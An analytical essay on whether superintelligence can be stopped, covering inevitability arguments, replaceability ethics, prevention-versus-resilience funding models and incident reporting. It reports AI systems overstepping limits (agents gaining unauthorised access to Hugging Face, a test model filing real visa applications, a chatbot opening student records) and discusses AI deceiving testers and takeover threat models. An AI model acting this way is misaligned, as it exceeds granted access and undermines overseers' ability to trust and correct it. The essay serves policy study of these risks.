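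Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will keep people in charge, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. This is a good reply to fears about unreliable AI, but Kulveit and colleagues are just as worried about AI that works well, since a machine that does exactly what its owner wants still replaces the worker. A better reply is that people could use AI to defend their own interests, for example by having it read every bill and expose any tricks. That might help a great deal while people's votes still decide who governs.

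### The one-attempt argument

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that humanity gets only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence, because nobody could try again after a failure. When a rocket explodes, engineers can find out why and improve the next one. But AI researchers can practise only on systems too weak to take over the world, and their methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

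If they are right, resilience offers very little protection here. Bernardi's remedies can make a disaster such as a blackout less severe, but they can't do the same for extinction. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover, because people have no experience living with machines more capable than themselves. So someone who gives up on preventing superintelligence and works on resilience instead is mostly working on a different danger.

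Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay five months before the book, but it answers much the same argument. They deny that there will be a single decisive test. They argue that an AI system has to prove itself on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would be taken away for repair the same day. They accept that AI systems sometimes deceive their testers, but regard this as an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage because they can look inside the system. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero.

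Their reply works best against an AI that is clumsy or takes orders too literally. It is weaker against one that understands it is being tested and behaves well until it no longer has to, because a safe system and a dangerous one would then both have long records of good behaviour. They also assume that an AI has only the access people give it, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems that nobody had given them. That incident supports both sides to some extent. People noticed, survived and became more careful, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the agents were far short of superintelligence.

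Calling the risk speculative doesn't settle much either. People who call it that give the example of an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements ruled it out. Waiting for more evidence worked because the measurements came years before the possible impact. Nobody knows whether research will resolve the uncertainty about AI risk before somebody builds a superintelligence.

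But Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that ordinary defences would help against misaligned AI as well as against criminals. An AI trying to seize power would need computers, money and perhaps laboratories. Secure software, DNA screening and careful banks would make these harder to get. Such defences might well stop a system about as capable as a skilled human team, such as the agents that Amodei fears could take over the internet. A far more capable system would probably find a way past them that no defender had thought of. Resilience therefore raises the capability level at which losing control becomes fatal, which could give people more chances to learn from failures, but it is unlikely to raise that level indefinitely.

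The two views conflict most over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and think three of them would help however AI develops. Those three include early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. The fourth includes encouraging competition and open models, which would give more people powerful defensive tools. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but changing course is hard once a model's weights are public.

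## Does "someone else will build it" justify building it?

A company that publishes a model's weights can argue that a rival would soon have published something similar, and lately that has usually been true. Frontier developers often give the same reason for building systems that they themselves call dangerous. People thus use the claim that AI is inevitable to justify building it, as well as to justify not trying to stop it.

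### The careful developer's argument

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote in the email, which a lawsuit later made public and the *OpenAI email archives* reproduce. He thought that since AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he proposed a project with safety as "a first-class requirement", and OpenAI began that December.

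Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and give a similar reason for building AI. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the company's position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have developers who care about safety at the frontier than developers who care less.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds a scientific reason to build advanced models. Some dangers may appear only in systems nearly as capable as people, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers without access to such models might miss what matters most. Anthropic acknowledges that this research could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. It also says that if alignment proves impossible, its job will be to warn the world and help prevent such systems from being built.

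The argument works only if AI is coming anyway, the new company is safer than its competitors, and its entry doesn't bring the danger much closer. In his email, Altman argued only for the first condition.

### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover noticed that this excuse would justify almost anything, since there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

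Glover judged actions by their consequences, so he looked for consequences that the scientist had overlooked instead of arguing that some jobs are wrong whatever happens. If the scientist turns the job down, he could do something useful with his time that his replacement might not have done. If he refuses on principle, his colleagues may start to think less of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. But Glover conceded that these side effects don't always decide the matter, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might be justified in taking the job.

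Many people would rather follow what Glover called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. One commenter on the OpenAI emails argued similarly that people should accept that AI will come but shouldn't be the ones who hasten it. Glover objected that other people may suffer because someone refused to take part in order to avoid guilt. If a careful company stays out and a reckless one causes a disaster, the careful company's innocence doesn't help the victims.

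Glover also addressed the idea that one person's contribution can be too small to count. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, which is still one lunch. Similarly, if 5,000 researchers together brought superintelligence forward by five years, the average share would be about nine hours. Across eight billion people, that adds up to about eight million years of lost time to prepare.

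Later writers turned the excuse that someone else would do the job into a way of measuring how much difference a person makes. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If someone slightly less able would have saved nine in the same job, she saves only one more life a week by taking it. By the same reasoning, an engineer at an oil company harms the climate only if the company emits more with her than it would with her replacement. MacAskill doesn't extend this reasoning to killers and concentration-camp guards, partly because he thinks there are much stronger moral reasons against such work than its consequences.

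80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, later warned that people were misusing the idea. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) argues that the harm someone does in a job still matters even if another person would have done it. Replaceability means only that the person's true effect is smaller than it looks.

A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog objected that the people who packaged risky mortgages before the financial crisis could never have given enough to charity to undo the damage, because it exceeded everything they had earned. This objection concerns a whole industry, while MacAskill was writing about one worker. Both can be right, because people who are each replaceable can still do great harm together. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that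 together harm people, even if it makes nothing worse by itself.

The replaceability argument is also harder to apply to AI companies than to individual jobs. When a scientist turns down a job, the laboratory can offer it to someone else. When OpenAI and Anthropic began, there was no open position for a second or third frontier developer that another company would have filled. If their founders had not started them, much of the talent and money would have gone to other AI projects, but fewer companies might have been competing.

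### Two months and a difference in safety

Suppose that without a certain company, a rival would launch superintelligence with a 20% risk of catastrophe. The company's entry brings the launch forward by two months. If safety research reduces the risk at a rate of 0.2 a year, as in some of the earlier examples, the rival's risk at that earlier date would have been 20.7%.

If the company launches first and is exactly as careful as the rival, it adds 0.7 percentage points of risk, much less than the total of 20.7%. If the company's risk is a tenth lower than the rival's, the total is 18.6%, and its entry lowers the risk by 1.4 points. So the company is responsible for the two months and for any difference in safety between it and the rival.

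The same reasoning limits the credit a company can claim. If a safe superintelligence would prevent most deaths, launching it two months before a rival would save about ten million lives. The company could take credit for those lives, but not for the people the technology saved later, because the rival would have saved them anyway.

Two months is a small change, though, and the company might not launch first. The table shows how much lower its risk has to be than its rivals' for its entry to break even:

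| How much sooner superintelligence arrives | If the company is sure to launch first | If it has a one-in-three chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3% lower | 10% lower |
| 6 months | 10% lower | 29% lower |
| 1 year | 18% lower | 54% lower |
| 2 years | 33% lower | 99% lower |

A company that brings superintelligence forward by two months needs to be only slightly safer than its rivals to justify building it. One that brings it forward by two years, with a one-in-three chance of launching first, has to be almost perfectly safe. These figures assume that the company doesn't change how careful its rivals are. If they copy its precautions, its entry can be worthwhile even if one of them launches first, but if they cut corners to keep up, its entry can do harm even if it launches first.

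### Did the careful entrants help?

Rivals have adopted several practices soon after Anthropic did, as OpenAI did with danger thresholds and outside evaluators. In September 2026, about five months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, OpenAI said it would at first limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. Amodei also writes that Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures, and that its peers have been coming to agree with its positions.

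Amodei is hardly a neutral witness, and the order of events doesn't prove that anyone copied. The non-profit evaluator now called METR helped develop the idea of danger thresholds, and it doesn't build frontier models. OpenAI had released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019, before Anthropic existed, because it feared misuse. (Amodei worked there at the time, which makes the credit even harder to assign.)

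The earliest evidence that these companies sped up the race predates Anthropic. According to *Core views on AI safety*, several of Anthropic's future founders worked out in 2019 how predictably models improve with size and data, and the same team led the training of GPT-3. Their work gave developers a good reason to spend more on compute.

OpenAI also attracted a great deal of money. Its founders first planned to raise $100 million, but OpenAI says they realised in 2017 that they would need billions a year. The company later changed its non-profit structure to attract the capital. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026. Its share sale in November brought in another $81.3 billion, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Some of that money would otherwise have gone to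 other AI companies, so not all of it sped up the field.

ChatGPT is the clearest case of acceleration. OpenAI was founded partly so that Google wouldn't develop advanced AI first, but its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave Google a reason to hurry. Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company announced its own chatbot within about ten weeks.

Anthropic had trained its first version of Claude that spring but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company says it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is close to a real example of the two-month calculation. Holding Claude back didn't prevent the chatbot boom, but it may have delayed the boom by a few months, if an early Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT.

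By June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI in the race. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it won't slow down alone, apart from admitting evaluators. A month later, Anthropic disclosed a six-week delay to its next model, which suggests that it will do slightly more than that. But a company has to stay near the frontier for its example to matter, so it can't build much more slowly than its competitors.

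Nobody can say whether all this has made AI safer on balance, because that would require a comparison with a world without these companies. Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or they might have helped it move faster. Google might have kept its chatbots in the laboratory for years, or another start-up might have forced it to release them. Internal records could narrow the plausible guesses by showing why a rival released a model or adopted a safeguard when it did. The OpenAI emails show why its founders acted, but not what Google would have done if they had not started OpenAI.

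Still, the argument seems weaker for OpenAI in 2015 than for Anthropic in 2021. In 2015 Google had no close competitor in building general AI, so a new company could start a race. By 2021 a race was under way, and one more entrant probably changed less. The argument also has no natural stopping point, because each new founder who distrusts the existing companies can reason as Altman did, and the field gets more crowded each time. When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were now competing to build a superintelligence that wouldn't.

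### Can believing it make it true?

If enough customers believe a sound bank will fail and withdraw their money at once, it runs out of cash and does fail. Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discoveries, used this example in 1948 when he coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". Glover described the same pattern in currencies. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer buy it. He called such effects spirals, and thought that people who say their own choice makes no difference often overlook them.

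A race for superintelligence can work in the same way if it is a stag hunt. In the earlier example, each side had to be 69% sure that the other would hold back before it would do the same. If both put the chance at 50%, both race, and each then has evidence that it was right to distrust the other. If both put it at 80%, both hold back, and their trust turns out to be justified.

Beliefs about inevitability also affect who works on AI. Drago notes that the industry depends on a small number of very able researchers, one of whom reportedly turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. Such researchers are easier to recruit if they think refusing would change nothing. Politicians who think a halt is hopeless may also decline to fund the tools needed to verify one.

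In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He is right that despair can discourage people from reducing a danger. But in the same essay he calls humanity's passage through powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable" and dismisses the idea of stopping it. The claim that AI can't be stopped can discourage people in the same way, especially when it comes from the head of a leading AI company.

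Confidence alone can't always prevent a bad outcome, though. A bank that has lost its depositors' money will fail however much they trust it. If racing is a country's best choice whatever its rival does, believing in cooperation won't help, and a country that trusts a cheat may end up worse off than one that trusts nobody. The remedy for a self-fulfilling fear is to give people good reasons for confidence, as deposit insurance does for banks and inspections might do for AI.

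There is little research on how these beliefs affect governments, and it is only suggestive. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev compare texts by people who fear extinction, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and critics of its present harms. They argue that all three groups treat the future of AI as already settled, and that this narrows the range of policies that seem worth discussing. Their own reading of the texts partly contradicts this, because the first group calls for a halt and the third says that communities can refuse harmful systems.

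Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that official AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach suggest that such promises can lock governments in, because once they have invested they need to show results. This is plausible, but neither paper tests whether any government rejected a restriction because it thought AI was unstoppable. Governments can also call AI inevitable and still regulate it, as France and Germany did when they backed the European Union's AI Act.

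The public seems much more willing than AI companies to slow down. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint, commissioned a survey in which 64% of Americans said nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. In June 2026, Americans were still wary of AI's effect on daily life, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026).

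These answers show what people want, which may be very different from what they expect. Someone who would like AI to slow down but thinks it can't is unlikely to choose a candidate over the issue. Politicians may then conclude that voters don't care much about it.

### Who gains from the claim?

People who build AI, invest in it or sell chips for it benefit if the public thinks nobody can stop it. The belief makes restrictions look pointless and relieves builders of some of the blame. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's shares still rose 17% on their first day. DMNews points out that those investors accepted the risk for a possible profit, but nobody asked the rest of the world whether it accepted the risk too.

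None of this shows that the claim is false. Altman wrote his email before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI product to defend, so he probably believed what he wrote, though he was also proposing to start the project himself. The Decoder notes that critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI to limit competition, so people suspect the same company of profiting both from fear of AI and from the belief that it can't be stopped. Campaigners who say AI can be stopped also need supporters and donations. These interests are a good reason to check each side's evidence more carefully, but they don't change the evidence on verification, supply chains and rivals' incentives.

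A company's interests matter more when judging whether it means what it says. Anthropic's bet depends on powerful AI "coming regardless", so if governments could prevent that, the company would lose its main reason for building. A developer that sincerely regretted the race would help governments do so, for example by paying for research on verification. It could also say in advance what agreement would be enough for it to stop.

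## How should effort be divided when nobody knows whether AI can be stopped?

Verification research, treaty campaigns and most other work on prevention achieve their main purpose only if governments eventually agree to limit AI. That dependence, which is the basis of the futility argument, is not by itself a reason to spend nothing on them. Nobody knows whether prevention is possible, and a small chance of removing a large danger can be worth more than a good chance of reducing a small one.

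### A bet that will probably lose

Let q be the chance that prevention is feasible. Suppose some sum of money raises the chance of successful prevention by one percentage point if prevention is feasible, and achieves nothing otherwise. Suppose also that success removes a 20% risk of catastrophe. On average, the money removes q × 1% × 20, or 0.2q, percentage points of risk.

Spending the same sum on resilience helps if prevention is impossible. In that case, it cuts the risk of a disaster that society could recover from. That risk is 5%, and the spending lowers it by 0.3% of its size, or 0.015 percentage points. The chance that prevention is impossible is 1 − q, so the average reduction is 0.015(1 − q) points. All these numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

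Spending on prevention and spending on resilience are equally good when q is about 7%. Someone who puts q at 10% thinks prevention is very probably futile but should still prefer it, because the money removes 0.02 points of risk if it goes to prevention and 0.0135 if it goes to resilience.

The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Prevention is the better use if q is above |
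|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Successful prevention removes only 10 points of risk | 13% |
| The money raises the chance of success by only 0.1 points | 43% |
| The money cuts the recoverable risk by 3% instead of 0.3% | 43% |
| Resilience helps just as much where prevention is feasible | 7.5% |
| An irreversible catastrophe counts ten times as much as a recoverable one | 0.7% |
| Where prevention is impossible, trying adds 0.1 points of risk | 37% |

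The 20 points are in line with industry estimates. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, lists recent estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, including 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei. He warns that such figures express how confident somebody feels and shouldn't be read like lottery odds. With Amodei's range, the threshold would vary only from about 6% to 13%.

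How much the money achieves matters more, and nobody has measured it for either strategy. If the estimate for prevention is ten times too high, the threshold rises from 7% to 43%. How to divide effort depends equally on whether AI can be stopped and on what another million dollars would do in either case, but people argue much more about the first.

The last row covers Carl Shulman's worry that a failed campaign could leave the world worse off. Even a fairly small chance of backfiring affects how effort should be divided more than a large chance of achieving nothing. A funder who doubts that AI can be stopped should therefore be pickier about which prevention projects to support. For example, research on how to count chips is very unlikely to backfire, but a law could do so if it stopped only the most careful developer.

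Some people object to adding up these risks at all. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies a country may choose, and that leaders should weigh national advantage only within that limit. Such a limit would rule out trading a slightly higher chance of extinction for a stronger economy. But no available strategy reduces the risk to zero, so governments would still have to decide how much risk is too much and estimate which strategies stay below that level.

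The example also reduces feasibility to a yes or no, which understates the value of prevention, because a failed attempt at a permanent ban might still cause a useful delay.

### Why the answer is usually a mixture

As the example stands, all the money should go to one strategy. In practice the first million dollars usually does more good than the hundredth, because funders pick the best projects first. Suppose twenty of these sums are available, and each one spent on a strategy achieves 10% less than the one before. The best division is then:

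| Chance that prevention is feasible | Sums for prevention | Sums for resilience |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 16 |
| 7% | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 20 | 0 |

Someone who is 98% sure that prevention can't work should still give it a fifth of the money. Someone who is only 50% sure should give nothing to resilience until prevention has received 25 sums, so splitting the money isn't always best.

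These figures describe how the whole world should divide its money. A single foundation should consider what others have already funded. If q is 20%, and other funders have spent twelve sums on prevention and none on resilience, the next sum should go to resilience. Individuals don't need to divide their time either, so a virologist can work only on pandemics and a chip engineer only on verification.

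### Measures that help more than one strategy

Delay and resilience work are more valuable together, because a year's delay can give volunteers time to catch up on repairs to a software library but doesn't help if nobody is repairing it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark summarises a research agenda on pacing AI in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). According to the agenda, whoever imposes a slowdown should say how people will use the time and how to tell whether the slowdown has succeeded or failed. The agenda also lists arguments against pacing, including that a slowdown may give people a false sense of security.

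Incident reporting is useful whichever strategy turns out to be right. A report of an AI agent breaking into a computer shows other companies what to fix and owners of similar computers what to protect. It might also persuade a government that a pause is necessary, or give two rival governments agreed facts to use in negotiations.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications this way in May and August, and officials processed none of them. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing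 a process for reporting them.

That was a change from September, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration's new AI framework had no process for telling the public about incidents involving unreleased models. But companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

Reports from the frontier companies alone would miss a lot. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Frontier companies might not hear about such a worm. Tests before release can't replace reporting either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that new abilities may appear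 only after release, and that people use general-purpose AI in too many settings for auditors to foresee every kind of accident.

Measures that help with both prevention and resilience suit people who don't know q. Suppose such a measure does 80% as much for each as money spent on that one alone. In the example, it would be the best use of the first sum for any q between about 2% and 23%.

### Does preparing weaken the will to prevent?

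If people feel ready for dangerous AI, they may try less hard to stop it. Even a small effect of this kind could cancel the benefit of spending on resilience. With q at 20%, the first sum spent on resilience removes 0.012 points of risk, and that gain would disappear if the spending also lowered the chance of successful prevention by 0.3 percentage points.

For years, many environmentalists similarly worried that talking about sea walls and drought-resistant crops would give polluters an excuse. In 1992 Al Gore, then a senator, called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". In 2007 the political scientist Roger Pielke and three colleagues wrote in *Nature* that adaptation had become a taboo, even though some warming was already unavoidable and poor countries, which had done least to cause it, would suffer most. Gore later wrote that he had been wrong not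 to pursue both adaptation and emissions cuts at once.

The worry that adaptation would distract from cutting emissions had some basis. In 2012 Rex Tillerson, who then ran ExxonMobil, said that people would adapt to climate change and called it an engineering problem. But avoiding talk of adaptation doesn't seem to have helped much, since the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly 40% between 1992 and 2007. Governments have since taken adaptation more seriously and also adopted much stronger policies to cut emissions. Adaptation still gets only about a twentieth of the climate spending that analysts can trace, so it has hardly displaced prevention.

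In experiments in the United States and New Zealand, people who had read or thought about adapting to climate change were generally at least as willing to support cutting emissions as people who hadn't. One reason may be that planning for a flood makes the danger feel more real. But the experiments only measured what people said shortly afterwards, so they can't show how a government or an oil company would behave over twenty years.

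The comparison between climate change and AI is reassuring up to a point. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little warming, so cutting emissions stays worthwhile however late it is, even for a country that has already built sea walls. With superintelligence, prevention may at some stage become impossible. People who mistook safer hospitals and banks for protection against superintelligence would also be badly wrong. Anyone who promotes resilience can make this mistake less likely by saying which harms resilience covers.

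### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a more radical worry in *AI Safety*, which is that making AI safer could make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she might then die instead of breaking a few bones.

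They think AI may be in the same position. They assume that a serious failure is certain, and suggest defining it as an event that kills at least 10,000 people. They also assume that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will go. Safety measures postpone that failure, and AI grows more powerful in the meantime. It follows that people who want things to go better shouldn't make AI safer. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, since cleaning a scalpel doesn't make later scalpels more dangerous.

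Cappelen and colleagues argue against the optimists' view that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They argue that fallible people have to write and enforce every safeguard, and that safeguards get harder to improve as they approach perfection, while doing damage takes no precision. Even if powerful AI helped with safety, a brief lapse could be enough for disaster.

They use "mitigation" to mean reducing the harm from a failure, as a net under the climber would. They don't object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, but they doubt that anyone could reduce the harm from the worst failures enough. They accept that some measures both help prevent failures and reduce their harm. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would make the climb safer and give the climber something to grab as she fell.

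The last reply is that the first failure isn't the only one that matters. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. They should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be much bigger. Cappelen and colleagues concede that AI could be like this and that the case needs careful weighing. They add that AI which seems safe attracts more funding, so preventing a small disaster might bring a larger one sooner.

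When others suggest that people could learn from an early AI disaster, Cappelen and colleagues answer that the lessons would probably spread too slowly. This reply seems to need only one more step to be decisive. If people neither learn enough from a small disaster nor are stopped by it, AI keeps getting more powerful and the large disaster still happens. Withholding safety measures would then have added the small disaster without preventing the large one.

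The assumption that failure is certain matters even more. Suppose that AI grows more powerful every year, and that a failure in year t does t units of damage. With a 20% chance of failure each year, the expected damage from the first failure is 5 units. Making AI safer, so that the yearly chance is only 10%, doubles the expected damage to 10, as the philosophers predict. Now suppose that the climb ends after ten years, because governments halt development or researchers solve alignment:

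| Yearly chance of failure | Expected damage if development never ends | If it ends after ten years | Same, but damage grows with the square of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 3.4 | 18.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.0 | 19.1 |
| 5% | 20 | 2.0 | 13.6 |

If the period of danger will eventually end, safety measures reduce the expected damage, because there is a chance of getting through it without any failure. The last column shows that if the danger grows fast enough, a modest improvement in safety can still do slight harm, while a large one helps.

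Safety work is worth more if people can eventually stop AI from becoming more capable, so people who work on alignment have a good reason to support prevention too. Cappelen and colleagues say their argument might justify banning some AI research or restricting hardware. Their point about funding also applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped to sell chatbots.

### Keeping options open

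A government can also try to avoid choosing too early. In 2026 the American research organisation RAND proposed a strategy called "Freedom of Action". As Clark summarises it, the United States should spend money now so that it can still change course once it knows more. It would invest in AI safety and in sharing the benefits of AI, learn to track compute at home and abroad, build technology to verify possible agreements, modernise its security agencies, and write emergency plans.

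RAND describes seven strategies that the country might later need:

- The United States leads and suppresses its rivals, develops safe superintelligence jointly with other countries including China, or relies on voluntary commitments and on being able to recover from incidents.
- It seeks a verifiable global moratorium, halts its own development and destroys foreign projects if necessary, or, if all else fails, builds hardened settlements where some people could survive.
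- It accelerates, and trusts markets and competition to make AI safe.

The best approach depends on five unknowns: how near the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can cooperate on restraint, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress other countries' AI programmes. The q in the example combines cooperation and suppression, because prevention is feasible if countries agree to hold back or if some can force the rest to. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* similarly finds that the best approach depends on how hard alignment is and how much time is left, and that cooperative development does best if alignment is easy and powerful AI is far off.

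Preparing for a halt can be well worth the effort even if a halt is unlikely. If there is a one-in-five chance that the United States and China will want a halt by the time monitoring equipment could be ready, they would otherwise have to wait one to five years for it, so building it in advance saves an average of ten weeks to a year.

But options expire as developers publish more weights and algorithms improve. A government that keeps studying its options while companies develop AI at full speed is in effect choosing acceleration, which Clark thinks describes current American strategy fairly well. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on brakes or seatbelts. (His own company builds one of the engines.)

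RAND's stated aim is to secure an American advantage as well as humanity's survival, and these aims can conflict. China is more likely to accept monitoring equipment that both countries helped design than equipment from a programme meant to keep the United States ahead.

Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends making the country resilient enough to avoid disaster during the AI race, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. This is a sensible precaution against a hostile state with better weapons, but a poor one if the main danger is superintelligence itself.

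### Oversight without a slowdown

Anna August, an AI auditor, doesn't expect a pause because she thinks any company or country would lose too much by stopping first. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026), she instead proposes three requirements that wouldn't force anyone to slow down. Developers would have to register frontier models before deploying them and report incidents by a legal deadline, and independent auditors would examine systems in testing as well as finished products.

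Her evidence comes partly from her own work. A university hired her to check a chatbot that answered questions about the academic calendar, and she found it had been opening students' personal records, though it did nothing with them. The engineers fixed the fault, but nobody officially recorded it, because no rule required them to. She calls the incident a near miss. The European Union's AI Act wouldn't have covered it, since the Act's reporting duties apply only to serious incidents in high-risk systems, and only from December 2027.

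Aviation shows that near misses can be worth collecting. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers would probably need similar protection. Without it, they would have good reason not to look for near misses. Somebody would also have to sort the reports. According to August, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September.

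August's reason for giving up on a pause supports only the claim that nobody will stop alone, but her proposals are worth adopting whether or not a pause ever comes. A government that wanted to enforce a pause would first need to know who was training which models, and would need inspectors with access to unreleased systems.

If the law only requires reports, a company can carry on even after an auditor reports something terrible. Registration before deployment would also not cover a model that a company never deployed and used only to build its successor. Her requirements would do much more good if a regulator could also order a company to stop.

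### Who would do what

These proposals ask different things of the people who might act on them:

| | Governments | Funders | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Freedom of action** | Build verification tools and emergency plans before deciding whether to use them | Pay for work that no agency will take on, such as unofficial talks between American and Chinese engineers | Find out which options will expire first |
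| **August's oversight** | Register models, set reporting deadlines and give auditors legal access | Support incident records that companies don't control | Work out which near misses predict serious failures |
| **The climber argument, if it is right** | Restrict dangerous research or hardware | Avoid safety work that mainly makes stronger AI easier to sell | Prefer methods that limit damage without making systems more powerful |

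Governments can follow the first two at once, and RAND's list already includes learning to see what frontier developers are doing. Only governments can pass the laws and negotiate limits with one another, so a private funder who wants prevention mostly has to pay for work that makes it easier for governments to decide. Resilience is more open to small efforts, because a foundation can pay to repair one software library or clean the air in one school without anybody's permission.

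Researchers could also reduce the uncertainty. At a q of 7%, where the two uses of money are equally good, someone who learned whether prevention was feasible before spending anything would get twice as much from the same sum. Nobody will know for certain in advance, but researchers could learn a good deal about q from a trial in which American and Chinese inspectors tried to monitor one data centre together. The trial would cost very little compared with the data centre.
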